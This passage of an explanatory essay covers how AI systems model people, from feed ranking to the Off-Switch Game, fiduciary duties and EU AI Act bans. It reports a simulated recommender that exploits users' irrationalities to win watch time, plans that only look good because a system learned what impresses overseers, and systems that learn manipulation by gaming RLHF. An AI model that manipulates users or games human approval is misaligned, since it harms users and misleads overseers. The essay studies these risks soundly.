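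Friends predict each other too. Someone who knows that you are short-tempered before breakfast may considerately save bad news for ten o'clock, but would admit to it if you asked and stop if you minded. An assistant could likewise ask the employee whether to send the reply now or hold it until nine, using the same prediction but leaving the decision with the employee. Respect therefore limits what a system may do with a model, and hidden steering is disrespectful whether the model is crude or detailed. Feeds are a harder case, because any order of posts steers the reader and nobody wants an explanation of every post. A visible choice between rankings would help only the readers who find it.

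### Everyone who gives advice simplifies

Defenders of simple models reply to all four complaints that doctors, banks and schools also rely on crude pictures of people, and that nobody could act without one. Refusing to write down a human model leaves an unexamined one in its place. Sorting a feed by newest first still assumes that people want recent posts, and that they want most of them from whoever posts most often. A restaurant that takes dessert orders only at the table is acting on what diners want in the evening rather than what they wanted at noon.

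The law sometimes requires simplification. Benthall and Shekman give the example of the prudent investor rule, which many US states have adopted. Under this rule, courts judge how a trustee invests by a general theory of sound investment instead of the individual beneficiaries' own ideas about it. In other fields, the law defines the interests of a reasonable person in a given role. These simplified human models protect people by giving a court something to compare the trustee's conduct with.

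Simplifying is not wrong in itself, and nobody can fairly demand a perfect model. But the comparison with doctors and trustees is weaker in the details. A doctor can notice that a patient hesitates and drop the standard assumption, while a model with a fixed β can't adjust in this way. Most patients see a doctor a few times a year, while social media users return every day to feeds that could reshape what they want. A trustee who puts their own interests first may be held liable in court, but a platform funded by advertising usually owes its users no such loyalty. A company could remove some of these differences, for example by letting people correct what the system has inferred about them.

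Even if a human model is explicit, the reward function trained with it may be hard to examine. The Boltzmann formula fits on one line, but the reward function that a company trains with it may be a neural network with billions of parameters. Nobody can simply read off which impulses the network has recorded as wants.

### What a better model makes possible

Replacing crude models with better ones carries a risk, because an accurate model of someone's weaknesses can also be used to exploit them. For example, a diner who discounts the future hyperbolically usually takes cake at the table but tends to choose fruit when ordering a day ahead. A dietitian who knew this would suggest ordering ahead, while a restaurant that made more money on cake would stop taking advance orders.

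Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated this danger with a video recommender. Each day, the recommender chooses one of 1,000 videos and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Every video has five features that relate to the user's preferences, such as genre, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches the whole video is

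exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the tricks that work on this user. Only the preferences affect how much the user benefits. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R², compared with 0 for doing something else.

A recommender with full information about the user got 77% of its videos watched but left the user worse off by about 2.4 on average. One that always chose the video closest to the user's preferences got only 46% watched and left the user better off by about 3. Two invented videos show why. The first is close to the user's preferences (Δ_R² = 0.04), but its tricks are a poor match for the user (Δ_p² = 0.74), so the user finishes it 46% of the time and gains 6 each time. The second is a moderate match on both (0.13 each), and a recommender that maximizes completions picks it because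 the user finishes it 77% of the time, even though the user loses 3 each time.

The size of the harm depends on the simulation's assumptions. If watching any video were worth 10 more, both videos would be good for the user, with average gains of 7.3 and 5.4, though the first would still be better. Gorman and Armstrong also treat tricks as worthless, though some viewers enjoy a cliffhanger. They model irrationalities as features of videos, so the simulation doesn't represent moods or preference reversals.

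They conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values. A system that knows only what people value has to offer them something they value to get its way, while one that knows only their weaknesses has to exploit those weaknesses. At the start of the simulation, the recommender that knew the user's preferences did less harm than the one that knew the irrationalities. But both kept learning from what the user watched and converged on the behaviour of the recommender that knew everything.

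Withholding knowledge of human weaknesses from a system that maximises viewing therefore only delays the harm, and the system's objective matters more. Gorman and Armstrong recommend learning values directly rather than deducing them from behaviour and biases, but they accept that nobody can infer values from behaviour without assumptions about how people err. A designer who wants to avoid mistaking impulses for wants needs some of the knowledge that an exploiter would use.

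### Doing without human models

A more radical response is to build AI systems that don't model people at all. Kumar and Garrabrant argued for more research on this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They were writing about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work, and about models of human approval as well as human choice.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that modeling humans can make a system's work harder to check. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network and the plan looks good to us. If the system has no information about what impresses people, this is decent evidence that the plan is good. If it has learned what people approve of, the plan may look good for that reason alone. Say that 10 of every 100 possible plans are good and all of those look good. If 5% of the bad plans also look good, a plan that looks good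 has a 69% chance of being good. If the system's information about people raises that 5% to 50%, the chance falls to 18%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject.

They also worry about bugs. A programming error that reverses a system's goal does less damage if the goal is solving puzzles than if it is satisfying human preferences. And since manipulating people takes much the same knowledge as modelling them, a small error could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. They are also concerned that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer.

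Kumar and Garrabrant list serious difficulties with their own proposal. It is hard to tell a system what to do without referring to what people want, and explicit instructions usually leave out something that matters. Even a seemingly neutral task, such as designing a transport network, carries information about people, because the network is for passengers. A system that could prove theorems or manufacture materials with atomic precision might be safe, but somebody would still have to use its abilities to bring about a good future. Oversight is also a problem, because a system will learn about people from their corrections if they correct its reasoning as well as its results.

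The proposal to avoid human models can't work for preference learning as it stands, because inferring what someone wants requires a human model by definition. It is also too late for today's chatbots, which learn about people from the text they train on. The argument is more useful for deciding which tasks to give to which systems. A program that searches for new materials doesn't need to know when engineers are tired or easily flattered, and people can test its results in a laboratory instead of relying on whether they approve of them. Kumar and Garrabrant say that human modelling should be done very well if it is a good idea and not at all if it is a bad one, which would leave little room for the crude models in wide use.

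### Asking first and limiting what the system may do

There are several compromises between deploying a simple model freely and refusing to model people. One is to build a system that is uncertain about what people want and checks before acting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a robot with this uncertainty can have a reason to let a person stop it, because the person's decision is evidence about what they want. This reason weakens as the person's decisions become less reliable.

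The angry email shows that a system that asks first still needs some idea of when the person is in a fit state to answer. Suppose that sending a reply is worth +4 if the employee will stand by it and −6 if they will regret it, with even odds. Sending without asking is worth −1 on average, and never sending is worth 0. If the employee approves only the replies they will stand by, asking first is worth +2. But an angry employee might also approve 90% of those they will regret, which makes asking worth −0.7, so it would be better not to offer. If waiting until morning cuts the 90% to 10%, asking is worth +1.7. Uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed with their example of a system that had a reason to manipulate people.

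Narrowing an assistant's authority is less ambitious and probably more dependable. An assistant that can draft emails but not send them does much less harm when it misreads someone. If that reduces H from 99 to 1, the required confidence falls from 99% to 50%, and a simple model may be good enough. Actions that people can undo are preferable for the same reason. Limiting how data is used helps protect people from exploitation. For example, a company might let its assistant use signs of anger to offer a delay, but withhold that data from its advertising sales team.

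People can also set their own rules in advance, like the participants in the 2020 experiment who limited their time on social media. The system then overrules people only when they have asked it to, which answers much of the complaint about paternalism. But such rules don't help naive people, who don't expect to need them. The rules also put a person's earlier plan ahead of what the person wants later, and the plan is not always right, so a short delay is safer than a complete block.

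The law has an older solution for people who must rely on someone with more knowledge or power. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a doctor, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the person they serve. Benthall and Shekman explain how to design AI systems for companies that owe such duties. The designer must establish the setting the system works in and whom it serves, then assess those people's best interests and combine them where they conflict, and only then make the system loyal and careful. Their checklist includes whether the assessment discounts future rewards and by how much, so the designer must confront the impulsive diner's problem.

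Under fiduciary duties, a user's consent isn't enough, since people rarely read the terms and a system can learn to get their agreement by exploiting their inattention. Benthall and Shekman also describe a legal disagreement about whether loyalty requires a fiduciary to follow instructions or gives it more discretion to act in the person's best interests. They give the example of an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident. An assistant that delays sending an angry message for ten minutes would be doing something similar, though the user might find that much more intrusive.

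Fiduciary duties address the danger of exploitation most directly, because they forbid a company to use its knowledge of people's weaknesses against them. They would also disrupt existing businesses. Critics ask how a platform could be loyal to its users while serving advertisers and shareholders. Benthall and Shekman reply that a company's directors already have to obey the law, and that penalties for betraying users would hurt shareholders too. A harder problem is that a loyal company can still be wrong about what its users want. Benthall and Shekman warn that behaviour is a poor guide to people's interests, and that someone may want a fiduciary because they can't act in their own interest. They suggest combining data with reasonable-person standards, but this still requires a human model.

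### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act restricts what companies may do with knowledge of people's weaknesses, but does not require their human models to be accurate. Three of its bans are relevant here, and all have applied since February 2025. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from the same month, explain how the Commission interprets them. Fines for violating the bans can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

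The ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission counts techniques that people notice but can't resist, which could include some appeals to impulse. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, and the guidelines specifically mention that a system may learn manipulative techniques because it can "game" RLHF. But a provider that has taken appropriate precautions is not in breach if the manipulation is merely incidental. The number of people affected helps determine whether harm is significant, so the scale argument has some legal weight. One stated purpose of the ban is to stop AI systems from reducing people to mere tools,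 which reflects the respect argument.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. One of the Commission's examples is a game that studies each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The ban does not protect adults merely because they are lonely, furious or bad at resisting temptation. Exploiting them could be illegal only under the first ban or other legislation. A company that honestly mistook a person's impulses for what they want would probably break neither ban.

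The third ban is on inferring people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission limits it to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. An employer's email assistant may therefore infer anger from the words of a draft, but not from how hard the employee types. A call centre may analyse its customers' voices for anger, but not its employees'.

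Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main requirements for such systems to 2 December 2027. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It kept the three existing bans and added one on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The Act's transparency rules, which cover emotion recognition, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A shop that reads its customers' moods from their faces must therefore already tell them, but the main high-risk requirements are a year away. If its system is on the market by then, those requirements will generally apply only once its design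 changes significantly.
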